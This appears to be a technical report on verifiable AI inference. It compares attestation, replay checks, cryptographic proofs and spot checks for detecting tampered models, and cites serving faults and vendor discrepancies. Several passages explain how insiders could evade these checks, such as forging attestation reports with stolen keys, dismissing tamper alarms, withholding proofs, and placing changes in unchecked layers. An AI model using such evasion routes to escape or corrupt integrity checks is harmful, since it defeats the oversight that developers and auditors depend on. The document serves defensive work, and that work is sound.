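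Measurements published since the workshop show that confidential computing can work well within a single server. Eight B200s have about 1,464 GB of usable memory, so a model with 1 TB of weights would leave about 460 GB for everything else. Eight B300s have roughly 2.3 TB. The largest model that Asad and Grunseid tested has 397 billion weights stored in 8 bits each, which take up only about 400 GB. A model with 3 TB of weights would need at least three of the B200 servers or two of the B300 servers. Asad and Grunseid did not measure confidential communication between servers, which they expect to be harder, so on this evidence the workshop's judgement still stands for the largest models.

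The performance loss from confidential mode depends on how a developer divides a model between accelerators. In one common method, the accelerators split each calculation and combine their results at every layer, and confidential mode encrypts this traffic. In tests with long prompts and short answers, Asad and Grunseid found that the loss rose from 9% to 14.5% as the prompt grew from 4,000 to 32,000 tokens. For a different model, with whole experts on separate accelerators and no splitting of attention, the loss fell from 11% to 2%.

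Attestation also has a gap on servers with several accelerators. On the B300 system, software on the host machine sets up the connections between accelerators. Yin and Wang note that the enclave can't verify this software or the routes it creates, so the developer has to trust whoever runs the host. They propose moving the software into its own enclave.

### Chip makers and physical access

An attestation report is only as reliable as the chip maker's keys. Gloria Z warns that someone who obtained the right key could sign a report for any measurement without owning a real chip. Outsiders can also do little to inspect a chip's design or manufacture, so they can't easily rule out a mistake or hidden weakness.

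A developer worried about its own staff may find this arrangement acceptable, because a dishonest engineer at an AI company has no special access to Intel's or Nvidia's keys. It gives less assurance against a government that could pressure the chip maker. Apple's requirement for two independent vendors helps here, because an attacker would have to compromise both.

Confidential computing removes most of what data-centre staff could do through software, but they still have physical access to the machines. Gloria Z writes that this access may let a rogue employee extract protected information, and that manufacturers originally designed these protections mainly against software attacks. If the information included a chip's attestation key, the employee might be able to make an unapproved server look like an approved one.

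Locked cages and cameras help deter staff from physically attacking servers. *AViD Workshop 2026* also calls for enclosures that prevent such attacks, or at least detect and record them. A tamper sensor makes it much harder to attack a server secretly, but the alarm has to reach someone who has no access to the server and can revoke its approval. If the site's own staff handle the alarms, a dishonest employee could dismiss one as a fault.

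Apple starts these checks at the factory. It photographs the server's components in high resolution, seals the machine and switches on a tamper sensor. Several teams inspect the machine again when it reaches the data centre, while an observer from outside Apple monitors the process. The server receives a certificate only after this inspection, and users' devices won't send data to a server without one.

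A developer can also limit the damage by keeping a list of the chips it owns. The API server would reject even a valid attestation from any other chip, and the developer could remove a chip from the list if it suspected the chip was compromised. This wouldn't help if the attacker had stolen a listed chip's key without anyone noticing.

### Attestation compared with replay

Attestation and replay have different weaknesses:

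| | Attestation | Replay check |
|---|---|---|
| Answers covered | Every answer, if the recipient checks the signature | A sample, such as 1% |
| Main parties to trust | The chip maker and the people who approve measurements | The people who run the verifier, the log and the random selection |
| One answer from unapproved software | Rejected | 1% chance of selection |
| Attack through a bug in approved code | Usually missed | Detectable if it changes the sampled answers |
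| Weights altered in memory after loading | Usually missed | Detectable if it changes the sampled answers |
| Altered system prompt | Detected only if the measured settings cover it | Detectable if the verifier supplies the approved prompt |
| False alarms from rounding | None | Depends on the threshold |
| Stored conversations | Not needed | Needed until the check |
| Extra computation | About 1–3% on one well-configured server, sometimes far more | Usually under 1.2% for a 1% sample |

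Attestation is much better than replay at stopping a single altered answer, provided the attacker can't take over the approved program. It also acts before the user sees the answer. Replay is better when the approved program itself has gone wrong, because it checks the model's output. It also works on ordinary hardware, so developers can use it for models too large for confidential computing.

The developer can run the replay verifier inside its own enclave. The verifier's administrator then couldn't quietly replace its code with a program that always reports a match. This would also make replay more private, because the API server could encrypt each logged conversation so that only the verifier's enclave could decrypt it, and the enclave could report the result without revealing the text. Private Cloud Compute in its present form could not support replay, because it deletes each request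 after sending the answer.

If both enclaves use the same maker's chips, one hardware flaw could expose both. A developer could reduce this risk by using Intel processors in the inference servers and AMD processors in the verifier. If both kept the same type of Nvidia accelerator, the change of processor would probably add little numerical noise to the replay, but both machines would still depend on Nvidia.

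## Cryptographic proofs of inference

A cryptographic proof of inference is a file that the server attaches to an answer to show that the specified model computed it. Even someone with complete control of the server cannot feasibly produce a valid proof for an answer the model did not compute. The method does not require an honest verifier with its own copy of the weights, as a replay check does, or an honest chip maker, as attestation does. Most of these proofs are zero-knowledge proofs, which also reveal nothing about the weights. Their main drawback is that generating them takes far more computation than generating the answers.

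### How a proof works

The developer first commits to the approved weights by publishing a short value that fixes all of them, which can go in the signed release manifest. *NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) uses the root of a Merkle tree. *ZKTorch* (Chen, Tang and Kang, 2025) uses a polynomial commitment, which treats a list of numbers as a polynomial and lets the prover reveal its value at one point without revealing the rest.

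The prover then rewrites the forward pass as arithmetic over a finite field. The field here is the whole numbers from 0 to p − 1, where p is a prime, and results wrap around like the hours on a clock. It can't represent fractional weights directly, so the prover multiplies each weight by a fixed scale and rounds it. With a scale of 1,024, 0.37 becomes 379. Multiplying two scaled numbers also multiplies their scales, so the prover must scale the result back down and prove that it did so correctly.

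Most of a model's arithmetic is matrix multiplication, in which each entry of the result is a sum of products. Suppose one row is (2, 5) and one column is (3, 4), so the entry is 2 × 3 + 5 × 4 = 26. Sun, Li and Zhang (2024), in *zkLLM*, and Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues (2026), in *DeepProve*, use the sumcheck protocol to verify such sums. In a field with p = 1,009, it works like this:

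1. The prover draws a line through each pair of numbers. The line a(x) = 2 + 3x gives 2 at x = 0 and 5 at x = 1, and b(x) = 3 + x gives 3 and 4.
2. The prover multiplies the two lines and sends the result, g(x) = 6 + 11x + 3x².
3. The verifier checks that g(0) + g(1) = 6 + 20 = 26.
4. The verifier picks a random number, say 7, and checks that g(7) = a(7) × b(7). Both sides equal 230.

A prover who claimed that the entry was 27 would need a different polynomial, such as 6 + 12x + 3x², to pass the third step. At x = 7 this polynomial gives 237, so it fails the fourth step. Two different quadratics can agree at no more than two points, so the false claim passes with a probability of at most 2 in 1,009. ZKTorch uses a 254-bit prime, which makes the probability negligible. The prover also can't invent a(7) or b(7), because both have to match earlier commitments.

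Real rows are much longer. For a row of 4,096 numbers, the two sides repeat the exchange 12 times, halving the number of terms each time. Multiplying two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices takes about 69 billion multiplications, but 12 rounds are enough to check a random combination of all the entries. The verifier doesn't have to be online, because the prover can derive each "random" number from a hash of the messages so far and save the whole exchange as a file.

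Functions such as the exponential in softmax are not simple sums and products, so the prover uses a lookup table of permitted input-output pairs. It combines each pair into one number and proves that every number it used appears in the table. If the numbers used are sᵢ, the table entries are tⱼ, and mⱼ counts how often the prover used each entry, then

Σᵢ 1 / (X + sᵢ) = Σⱼ mⱼ / (X + tⱼ)

for every X at which both sides are defined. With a table of 3, 5 and 7, a prover that used 3, 3 and 5 would set the counts to 2, 1 and 0. If it had used a 4, no counts would balance the equation. The verifier tests it at one random X.

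A table doubles in size with each extra bit of input. *NanoZK* uses 16-bit tables with 65,536 entries, but a 24-bit table would need 16.8 million. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025) describes splitting long inputs into pieces of 5 to 12 bits. Sun and colleagues do something similar for softmax. The exponential of a sum is the product of the exponentials, so three tables of 256 entries can replace the 24-bit one.

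Finally, the prover shows that each layer's input is the previous layer's output. The verifier needs only the request, the answer, the proof and the commitment to the weights.

### What proofs add against insiders

An intruder who controls the inference server can withhold an answer or send one without a valid proof, but can't make an altered answer pass verification. If the intruder has loaded a hidden adapter, for instance, the answers will no longer match the committed weights.

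Unlike a replay verifier, a proof verifier holds no secrets, so a developer can have as many as it likes, including some run by customers or outside auditors. An insider who corrupts one doesn't affect the others.

Some insiders could still defeat the system. As with a signed manifest, the developer has to control who can replace the published commitment, and the proof has to cover the approved system prompt as well as the weights.

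Polynomial commitments of the kind used in ZKTorch depend on public settings generated from a secret number, and anyone who learned that number could forge proofs. If a developer let one engineer generate the settings alone, that engineer could make any answer pass verification. Chen and colleagues note that a group can generate the settings together, and that the secret stays hidden if at least one member is honest. *NanoZK* uses a commitment scheme that has no such secret.

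The proof software can also have bugs. If the translation into field arithmetic leaves out a check on some step, a dishonest prover can insert any value at that point. Security therefore depends on careful review of the translation as well as on the cryptography.

### Costs per layer, per pass and per token

Published figures for proof overhead use different units, and summaries often mix them. A forward pass is one run through all the layers of a language model. A server makes one pass for each token it generates, but it can process a finished text in a single pass, as in a replay check. The overhead reported per forward pass may therefore cover one token or thousands.

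| System and model | What the figures cover | Proving time | Proof size | Verification time | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM, 13 billion weights | One forward pass | Under 15 minutes | Under 200 kB | 1–3 s | Nvidia A100, according to Wang |
| ZKTorch, Llama-2-7B | One forward pass on one token | 2,645.5 s | 22.85 MB | 100 s | 64-thread Intel server, 4 TB of memory |
| NanoZK, test model of width 128 | One layer | 94 s | 5.7 KB | About 1.8 s | Intel processor, 64 GB of memory |
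| NanoZK, GPT-2 width (projected) | One layer | About 68 s | About 6.9 KB | About 30 s | GPU for proving, processor for verifying |
| DeepProve, GPT-2 | All generated tokens | 0.34 s per token | – | 1–3.7 s | – |
| DeepProve, Gemma 3 | All generated tokens | 0.70 s per token | – | 1–3.7 s | – |
| DeepProve, distributed | All generated tokens | 0.03 s per token | – | – | Several machines |

zkLLM is now mainly of historical interest. Sun and colleagues believed it was the first proof system designed for large language models, and later papers still use it as a baseline. They describe their proof as covering the entire inference process, but Gailly and colleagues say that it concentrates on particular components, such as softmax. They also describe the system by Qu, Sun and colleagues, in *zkGPT*, as a partial implementation for a single token. DeepProve covers a whole response and, by their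 measurements, is 20 to 60 times faster than earlier work. It avoids proving every step of the generation process separately and instead certifies the finished sequence.

ZKTorch takes 100 seconds to verify the forward pass for one token, whereas a developer with the weights could repeat that pass on an accelerator in a fraction of a second. Its advantage is that it handles many types of model, including image classifiers and speech recognisers.

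Wang measured complete layers only up to a width of 128, whereas Llama-2-7B has a width of 4,096. Wang extrapolated the figure of 68 seconds per GPT-2 layer from CPU measurements and published GPU speedups. This implies that proving all 12 layers would take about 14 minutes in sequence on one GPU, or about two minutes on 12 GPUs. However, Wang's comparison table lists the per-layer time beside whole-model times of 15.8 seconds for zkLLM and 21.8 seconds for zkGPT.

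Karvonen and colleagues cite zkLLM as taking 986 seconds to commit to the weights of a 13-billion-weight model and 803 seconds to prove each forward pass. They also repeat an estimate that a 2,000-token answer would take about 23 days of commitments and 18 days of proving. The actual time should be much lower, because a developer has to commit to its weights only once per release and one forward pass can cover many tokens.

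Checking fewer layers also saves time. Wang describes a partial audit that starts with the layers where tampering would affect the output most. The audit gives no protection against changes to the unchecked layers, so the prover must not know which layers will be checked until it has committed to all the intermediate results.

### The model and sampling covered by the proof

Proof systems for machine learning approximate floating-point numbers with fixed-point ones, like the 379 above. The proof therefore covers a slightly different model from the one an ordinary server runs.

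The approximation does little harm to average quality. With ZKTorch's settings, the language model BERT scored 90.1% on its benchmark instead of 90.9%, and GPT-J scored slightly higher than its reference on a summarisation test. Wang found no measurable change in how well three language models predicted text when they used his lookup tables. But two models with similar scores can still write different answers.

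A developer could serve the fixed-point model itself. It would have to run its safety tests on that version, but the results would be exactly repeatable, because the order in which whole numbers are added doesn't change their sum. Alternatively, it could serve the floating-point model and compare each answer with a separate fixed-point run. That comparison has to allow for differences that arise without tampering, and the proof, like the one in *Seal, Then Sample*, applies only to the fixed-point run.

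A proof like *NanoZK*'s covers the computation only up to the logits, so sampling needs its own check, as it does with activation fingerprints. At temperature zero, the verifier can check that each token has the highest logit. For higher temperatures, Pal, Zahran and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs*, suggest a separate zero-knowledge proof for each sampling step. They expect these proofs to require little computation because sampling itself requires little. The proof would also have to use a seed that the server couldn't choose.

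The alternative is to give the verifier the logits and let it repeat the sampling. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens and two bytes per logit, the logits for a 500-token answer would take up 150 MB. They would also reveal a lot about the model to an outside verifier.

DeepProve certifies the output sequence, which suggests that its proof covers the choice of tokens, at least at temperature zero. A developer that uses random sampling would need to confirm that the proof also covers the exact sampling rule it uses.

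### Spot checks on the model's activations

Anchuri and colleagues avoid most of the cost by checking only a small part of the calculation. The server saves the activations from a forward pass and commits to them with a Merkle tree. The verifier then picks a random value in the output and traces a random path back to the input, one value per layer. At each layer, the server reveals the chosen activation aⱼ, the activations aᵢ that feed into it and the weights wᵢⱼ that connect them. The verifier checks that

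aⱼ = φ(Σᵢ wᵢⱼ · aᵢ)

where φ is the layer's nonlinear function. The revealed weights have to match the developer's commitment.

The researchers first considered checking isolated values, but different models often behave almost identically in their early layers, so a server running the wrong model would still pass many of those checks. A full path includes the late layers and ends at the input, which the server can't change.

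The scheme relies on a statistical assumption, called trace separation, that if two models give very different outputs, their activations must also differ in enough places for a random path to find a discrepancy. To test this, Anchuri and colleagues compared the chat and base versions of Llama-2-7B on 25 texts. The average discrepancy rose from about 0.013 in the first block of layers to 0.267 in the last. They also tried to forge activations for Llama-2-7B, and none of the forgeries came close to passing in about 3.5 million path checks.

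They ran both their system and zkLLM on Llama-2-7B with an Nvidia RTX 3090:

| | Random paths | zkLLM |
|---|---|---|
| Time to commit or prove | 5.8 ms to commit | 388.3 s to prove |
| Proof size | About 1.7 MB | 183 kB |
| Verification time | 12.44 ms | 2.36 s |

The zkLLM proof size comes from the original paper. The 1.7 MB figure assumes that the verifier already has the weights. If it has only a commitment to them, the server must also send the relevant weights, and the total rises to about 3.4 MB. The 5.8-millisecond figure is for a text of 64 tokens and excludes the time to run the model.

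The developer gives up protection against small changes. Anchuri and colleagues' formal argument covers a server that runs a substantially different model, but not one that alters the output arbitrarily. If an attacker changes a single value in a layer of N values, one random path has at most a 1/N chance of finding it, or about 0.02% for N = 4,096. A 99% chance of detection would take nearly 19,000 independent paths, or about 32 GB at 1.7 MB each. Replaying the answer would take far fewer resources. The researchers say that sophisticated changes to a language model's output could be very unlikely to be detected, and they leave full protection as an open problem.

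The scheme also reveals some weights and activations, so it is not zero-knowledge. This disclosure matters little inside the company but could be a problem if outsiders requested many checks. The verifier must also allow for floating-point rounding.

The method therefore suits customers who suspect a provider of routinely using a cheaper model. A developer could use it to check quickly whether the whole model has been swapped, but not to find one altered line of code.

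Pal and colleagues propose a different shortcut for services that process encrypted prompts. The user hides a few test tokens in the prompt and compares their logits with known values. The server can't tell which tokens are tests, so it can't treat them differently. Honest runs differed by at most 10.9 on the researchers' distance measure, while a single step of fine-tuning produced a difference of at least 471. With one encryption method, the check took about a fifteenth as long as the best zero-knowledge proof of a Llama-2-7B forward pass. To use this check, most developers would have to start computing on encrypted data, which itself takes a lot of computation.

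### Two servers and a referee

In refereed delegation, two servers process the same request, and a referee steps in only if their answers differ. This guarantees a correct result only if at least one server is honest. Anchuri and colleagues describe a version for AI models, based on a method that the blockchain systems Arbitrum and Optimism already use for other computations.

Both servers commit to every intermediate result. The referee compares their results at the halfway point. If the results match, the first step where the servers disagree is in the second half, otherwise it is in the first. The referee keeps halving the range until it finds that step, then recomputes it. A calculation with 50 million intermediate values, roughly the number in the Llama-2-7B test, takes about 26 rounds. The referee can be an ordinary computer because it needs only the weights for the disputed step.

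To protect against insiders, the servers need separate administrators, because the referee does not check an altered answer if both servers return it. The servers must also produce bit-for-bit identical results, or harmless rounding differences would cause constant disputes.

Running every request twice doubles the computation and puts the weights in another place where someone could steal them. A developer could send only a sample of requests to the second server, which would make the scheme much like a replay check. The referee would then help when the developer doesn't know whether to trust the inference server or the verifier.

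### How close proofs are to real time

With several machines, DeepProve can prove GPT-2 inference at 1,855 tokens a minute, or about 31 a second. That is faster than most people read, so real-time proofs are already plausible for small models. However, GPT-2 dates from 2019, and its smallest version has only 124 million weights.

If DeepProve's GPT-2 result was for that version and proving time grew in proportion to the number of weights, a model with 500 billion weights would take about 23 minutes per token without distributed proving, or eight days for a 500-token answer. A mixture-of-experts model might take less time because it uses only some of its weights for each token, and better algorithms could also shorten the proving time. This rough extrapolation shows how far the measured results are from what a frontier model would require.

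Adding machines shortens the wait for a proof but doesn't reduce the total computation. Anchuri and colleagues say that cryptographic proofs typically take at least 1,000 times as much computation as the original task, and Pal and colleagues still describe proofs for language models as thousands of times slower than ordinary inference. If a proof takes 1,000 times as much computation as the answer, proving 1% of answers would take ten times as much as running the whole service. To keep the extra computation to 1%, a service with 10 million answers a day could prove only 100 of them. With about the same amount of computation, it could replay roughly 100,000.

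If an intruder altered 1% of all answers, those 100 proofs would have a 63% chance of covering at least one altered answer. As with replay, the developer would have to choose which answers to check after the server had produced them. It would also have to treat a missing proof as a failure, because otherwise the intruder could withhold the proof for an altered answer and blame a crash.

Proof systems have improved quickly. Chen and colleagues cut the proving time for GPT-2 from 3,601 to 599 seconds on the same machine, and Gailly and colleagues now report about a third of a second per token on a different setup. Further gains of this size would change how practical these proofs are for deployed models. But none of the measured results here are for a model with more than 13 billion weights, and Wang excludes real-time conversation from *NanoZK*'s intended uses.

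### When a developer would still want a proof

A developer that can rerun its own model has little reason to use proofs for routine internal checks. Replay takes much less compute and can test the floating-point model that users actually receive.

A proof is more useful when the verifier can't have the weights. For example, a regulator might want to confirm that the approved model made a particular medical or legal decision. The developer could keep the user's request secret from the regulator, because *NanoZK* can commit to the input instead of revealing it. An outside verifier also protects against executives who could order every internal team to ignore a failed check.

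A developer might also need to settle a dispute about one answer, such as a customer's claim that the developer's model had written malicious code. The developer could spend hours or days proving what the approved fixed-point model produces from the logged request and seed. If that output matched the disputed answer, the customer could confirm the result without trusting the developer's staff. A mismatch would not by itself show who changed the answer.

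Small components may be the most practical place to start using cryptographic proofs. Many services use a separate classifier to decide whether to block an answer, and an insider who disabled it could do a lot of damage without changing the main model. If the classifier is about the size of GPT-2, proving its decisions could take seconds instead of days, while replay checks cover the larger model.

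## Why developers would adopt it, and what has been built

A developer could run replay checks for years without catching a saboteur, so the expense is easier to justify if the checks have other uses. The same checks can find faults in the serving software, trace an answer to a particular release, check on the cloud companies that run the model, and show auditors that the model they tested is the one in use. The evidence is strongest for finding serving faults, which appear in the public record much more often than attacks on deployed models.

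### Three faults at Anthropic in 2025

In August and early September 2025, three faults in Anthropic's serving systems made some of Claude's answers worse. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), users began complaining in early August. At first, the company couldn't distinguish their complaints from the usual variation in feedback, and it didn't begin investigating until late August.

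The first fault was in the routing. From 5 August, about 0.8% of requests for Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for a forthcoming feature that would let the model read up to a million tokens at once. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic distributed requests made the problem worse. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message misrouted. The router also tended to keep each user on the same server, so some people got one bad answer after another. Anthropic deployed a fix on 4 September.

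A replay check would have caught this only if the verifier had used the length of each request to choose which server configuration should have handled it. Both configurations were presumably approved, so a verifier that copied the configuration from the server's log would have reproduced the bad answer and reported a match. On a service with 10 million responses a day, a 0.8% fault affects 80,000, and a 1% sample would include about 800 of them. But Anthropic didn't publish how much the two configurations differed numerically, so it is hard to judge how many of those 800 would have failed the check.

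The second fault began on 25 August, when Anthropic misconfigured servers that run on Google's TPU chips. An optimisation then occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very rare. A user who asked a question in English might find a Thai greeting in the middle of the answer, and some code contained obvious syntax errors. The fault affected two Opus models until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September. Replaying a single sampled answer that contained such a Thai word on a correctly configured machine would almost certainly have caught the fault, because rounding can't account for a word to which the approved model gives an extremely low probability.

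The third fault was a compiler bug that sometimes made the TPU servers drop the most likely token. Before choosing a token, Claude keeps the most likely candidates, up to a combined probability of, say, 99%, and discards the rest. To find those candidates quickly, the servers used an approximate method that should have made mistakes only among the unlikely ones, but the bug sometimes made it return completely wrong results. Engineers had noticed missing tokens in December 2024 and added a workaround. In August 2025 they fixed what they thought was the cause, a mismatch between 16-bit and 32-bit arithmetic, and removed the workaround. The workaround had been hiding the compiler bug, which now began to affect users. Anthropic undid the change for Haiku 3.5 on 4 September and for Opus 3 on 12 September.

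Token-DiFR, the test that scores each token against the seed, is well suited to detecting this kind of fault. Suppose the temperature is zero and the model gives one token a 95% probability and the next 3%. If the server outputs the second token instead of the first, the score is the gap between their logits, ln(0.95 / 0.03), or about 3.5. In the matched-hardware experiment with Qwen3-30B-A3B, only about one honest token in 100,000 scored above 2.4.

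Whether the compiler bug appeared depended on the batch size, and even on whether engineers had switched on their debugging tools. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time, so the bug was hard to reproduce by hand. A replay check doesn't need to reproduce a fault, because it compares an answer already sent with a correct run. This works only if the verifier doesn't have the same bug. Anthropic's engineers got correct results on ordinary processors, so a verifier that sampled on one would have avoided the problem.

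Karvonen and colleagues describe the missing tokens and the Thai characters as one bug, but Anthropic traces them to separate changes.

Anthropic's usual benchmarks, safety evaluations and trial releases to a small group of users missed all three faults. Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a benchmark that marks only the final answer may miss it. Replay scores every token and would still count the mistake. Anthropic's privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read, but a verifier can replay a conversation without showing it to anyone unless the check fails. The faults produced different symptoms on different platforms, and the complaints seemed random. Grouping a verifier's failed checks by server type and date would probably have pointed to the TPU servers and the changes of late August.

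In response, Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations, continuous evaluation of its production systems and better debugging tools. Adding a replay check would have taken considerable work, because the company serves Claude on Amazon, Nvidia and Google chips. It would have needed a verifier for each type of chip or a test loose enough to accept the differences between them.

### Companies that serve Kimi K2

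A developer may also want to check partners that run its model. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, publishes the weights of its Kimi K2 model so that other companies can serve it. In *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025), Moonshot complains that performance varies between vendors and that there is no easy way to check it. The low similarity scores that Karvonen and colleagues cite, 61% to 72% for some vendors, come from Moonshot's comparison. The scores describe how the model calls tools (outside programs such as a search engine).

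A vendor can score badly without cheating. In vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, for example, an engineer reports running Kimi K2 with the vLLM serving software and getting 218 valid tool calls on a test where Moonshot's own service produced 1,286. The table lists the causes he found and one that Moonshot reported, and shows whether replay would catch each.

| Cause | Effect | Would replay catch it? |
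|---|---|---|
| The software left out the marker that opens the model's turn | The model continued the user's text instead of answering it | Yes, if the verifier builds the prompt itself from the approved template |
| The template handled empty messages incorrectly | Stray code appeared in the prompt | Yes, on the same condition |
| The program that reads tool calls was too strict | It discarded usable calls after the model had written them | No, unless the verifier also checks what the user received |
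| The software had no filter for unavailable tools | The model called tools that the user hadn't offered | Yes, if the approved release includes the filter |
| A vendor used the wrong temperature or sampling limits | Benchmark scores fell | Probably, if the difference is large; a small one may need thousands of tokens |

After Moonshot corrected the template, valid calls rose to about 1,000. A verifier that copied the finished prompt from the vendor's log would have missed the first two faults, just as it would miss an altered system prompt.

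Moonshot AI tests vendors by the quality of their answers. Its *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* reports that wrong sampling settings explained a significant share of the strange benchmark results, and that differences between its own service and other companies' were widespread. Moonshot released a set of tests that cover images, long answers and tool calls, among other things. A full run took about 15 hours on two servers with eight accelerators each, or 240 accelerator-hours. That is reasonable for approving a new vendor, but the run can't detect a change the vendor makes the next day, or one that affects a single customer.

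Replay could check a vendor's real traffic, but the vendor would have to record the seeds and share its customers' conversations. Moonshot has little power to demand this of companies that simply download its weights. A developer that keeps its weights secret chooses its partners and can require this in their contracts.

Anthropic's postmortem also shows how much a fault's frequency can vary between partners. Misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's Bedrock but stayed below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI. The other two faults affected neither service. Replay would find the misrouting much sooner on Bedrock than on Vertex AI, because at a rate of 0.0004%, a 1% sample of 10 million requests a day would include an affected answer only about once every two and a half days.

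### Attackers and disputed answers

There appears to be no public case of verifiable inference catching an attacker. The claim that it would catch one rests on experiments and the sampling arithmetic, and both favour the developer when tampering is widespread. Protection against weight theft may be the easiest benefit to argue for inside a company, because the weights are among its most valuable property and verification slowed their theft more than 200-fold in one experiment.

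Developers will more often want to trace an answer to the release that produced it. If a customer complains that a model wrote dangerous code, the developer needs to know which version wrote it. A signed log entry containing the hash of the release manifest is normally enough. Replay or a proof is necessary only when someone may have tampered with the server. Customers might also pay for evidence of which model was used. Mint's *What is FlashProve?* gives the example of a software company that wants to prove that a particular cybersecurity model examined its code.

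Signatures can also cause outages. Anthropic's *Elevated errors* (2026) reports that on 23 January the company's service rejected signatures attached to Claude's reasoning. The errors affected customers who moved conversations between Anthropic's own service, Bedrock and Vertex AI, and for several hours Anthropic advised them not to mix the three. This signing feature predates Anthropic's verification project, but a developer that signs all its traffic takes on the same kind of risk.

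### Evidence for auditors

Outside evaluators often have few resources and little insight into how a developer works, according to *AViD Workshop 2026*. They test a model before release and then have to trust the company to keep serving the same model. Verifiable inference could replace some of that trust, but it would add little if the developer's own staff ran the replay check and reported that it passed. Evaluators need an attestation, a cryptographic proof or control of the verifier.

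The last option may become easier to arrange. Anthropic (2026) has committed to embedding independent evaluators in the company with deeper access than outside evaluators usually get, and planned to publish a policy proposal on the subject by 15 December. An embedded evaluator could run the replay verifier on the company's premises, so the weights would not have to leave.

The auditor also has to know what the approved release contains. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* describes a June 2026 case in which the developer itself planned a hidden change. Anthropic disclosed in the system card for its Fable model that it would use a classifier to look for people using Fable to develop advanced language models. It would then silently make Fable's answers worse through methods such as "prompt modification, steering vectors, or parameter-efficient fine-tuning". (A steering vector is a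 set of numbers added to the model's activations to push its behaviour in some direction.) After public criticism, Anthropic changed the policy and now visibly sends such requests to another model, Opus 4.8.

An internal replay check would have passed all of those degraded answers, because the company had approved the classifier and the changes it triggered. An auditor who verified only the main weights might have missed the changes too. Forethought, a research organisation, points out that a company could apply such hidden changes to one political party or even one person. It wants companies to promise not to make hidden changes and to publish standards for the whole system as well as the model, with outside verification later. For that verification to work, the manifest would have to list every classifier, adapter and conditional instruction, and be visible to the auditor.

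### Anthropic's inference verification project

In February 2026, Anthropic promised to choose one to three ambitious security projects by 1 April. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), an archive of its old targets, lists seven candidates, including a study of confidential computing throughout model development. By 2 April, Anthropic had chosen verifiable inference, which was not on the list, and a trial of working under extreme security on isolated networks.

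By 30 September, Anthropic aimed to build a prototype of "provable inference", a method of signing outputs so that each could be traced to a specific set of weights. It was concerned about attackers rather than serving faults, and expected that very sophisticated ones might one day modify its models after training, either to sabotage its work or to make the models serve the attackers' ends.

On 5 May Anthropic moved the deadline for its isolated-network project, whose first phase was an inventory of the necessary components, from 15 May to 30 September. The company wanted the staff for a broad programme of ordinary security improvements, and early discussions had made it doubt that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. The change did not affect the inference prototype, which was due on 30 September from the start.

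On 19 October Anthropic reported that it had met the goal. It had built a prototype that works on live traffic and confirms which set of weights produced the answers. It had also begun signing all its "internal token traffic", which had caught one "extremely rare, benign integrity glitch". The company replaced the name "provable inference" with "inference verification". It said the old name suggested a narrower approach than necessary, because it could achieve its aim of high assurance in the integrity of the tokens in several ways.

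All of this is Anthropic's own account, and there appears to be no public technical description of the prototype. In the update, Anthropic gives no figures for the share of answers checked, the false-positive rate or the cost, and doesn't say who controls the verifier and the signing keys. This may be because it removes some details from the public roadmap to protect its intellectual property and avoid helping attackers. Keri Warr, an Anthropic employee, co-wrote the Token-DiFR paper and the work on detecting slow leaks, so the prototype may well use replay.

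Anthropic credits the signing with catching the glitch. This is encouraging but hard to interpret. A signature detects changes made after signing, so the fault was probably in how the text moved between machines, not in which model wrote it. One harmless fault is also too little evidence to estimate how often the system would catch deliberate tampering.

### FlashProve and other prototypes

In early November 2026, Anthropic released FlashProve, the cryptographic prototype it developed with researchers at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare. It is separate from the system that runs on Anthropic's production traffic. FlashProve works on Llama 4 Maverick, a far larger model than those in the zkLLM and ZKTorch results. Maverick is a mixture-of-experts model, so the prover handles only about 17 billion of its weights per token.

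In measurements reported by Help Net Security, one Nvidia H100 accelerator proved about 110 tokens a second, so a request of 1,024 tokens took roughly nine seconds. The proof was 18.78 MB, and an ordinary processor with 24 threads checked it in about 17 seconds. Committing to the weights took about 39 minutes, and one commitment covers about 16 million requests. Per accelerator, proving took about 72 times as much computation as running the model with vLLM, and about 94 times as much at the heaviest load.

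Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that those ratios compare proving with prompt processing. A replay check is also essentially one round of prompt processing, so one proof takes as much computation as roughly 72 to 94 replays. A developer with enough computing power for 100,000 replays a day could instead produce about 1,100 to 1,400 proofs, compared with about 100 if proofs took 1,000 times as much computation as the answers.

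FlashProve proves the output of a version of Maverick that uses whole-number arithmetic and 4-bit weights. Ticong reports that researchers scored 192 replies from an ordinary floating-point version, and none matched the whole-number model's top choice at every position. As with other cryptographic proofs, a developer would have to serve the whole-number version or accept a looser check. The team proved the protocol's security properties in Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, but the guarantees don't automatically cover the fast verifier people would use every day. The code is an unmaintained research release, and Anthropic has announced no plans to use it in its products.

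Other companies are working on related systems, mostly for outside inspectors. According to Free Times' *U.S. Bans Anthropic Models as AI Arms Race Drives Need for Verification* (2026), Lucid Computing, a company of about 50 people, is building software that runs inside a chip's trusted execution environment and lets an inspector check whether a particular model is running without revealing anything else. Amodo Design reruns parts of a data centre's work to confirm that the centre is running an approved model and not training a new one. Either method could also be useful inside a company. Among larger firms, Google and NVIDIA sign model files and Apple lets users' devices check its servers, but none of those measures recomputes the model's answers.

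### Whether ordinary controls are enough

A sceptical executive might object that access control and two-person approval are cheaper than verifiable inference. Every AI company needs them anyway, they apply to all traffic instead of a sample, and they can stop a change before it reaches a user. Anthropic's decision in May 2026 to postpone the isolated-network project in favour of ordinary improvements, because it had limited staff, gives this objection some support. The company also describes security as only as strong as its weakest link. However, it kept the deadline for the inference prototype.

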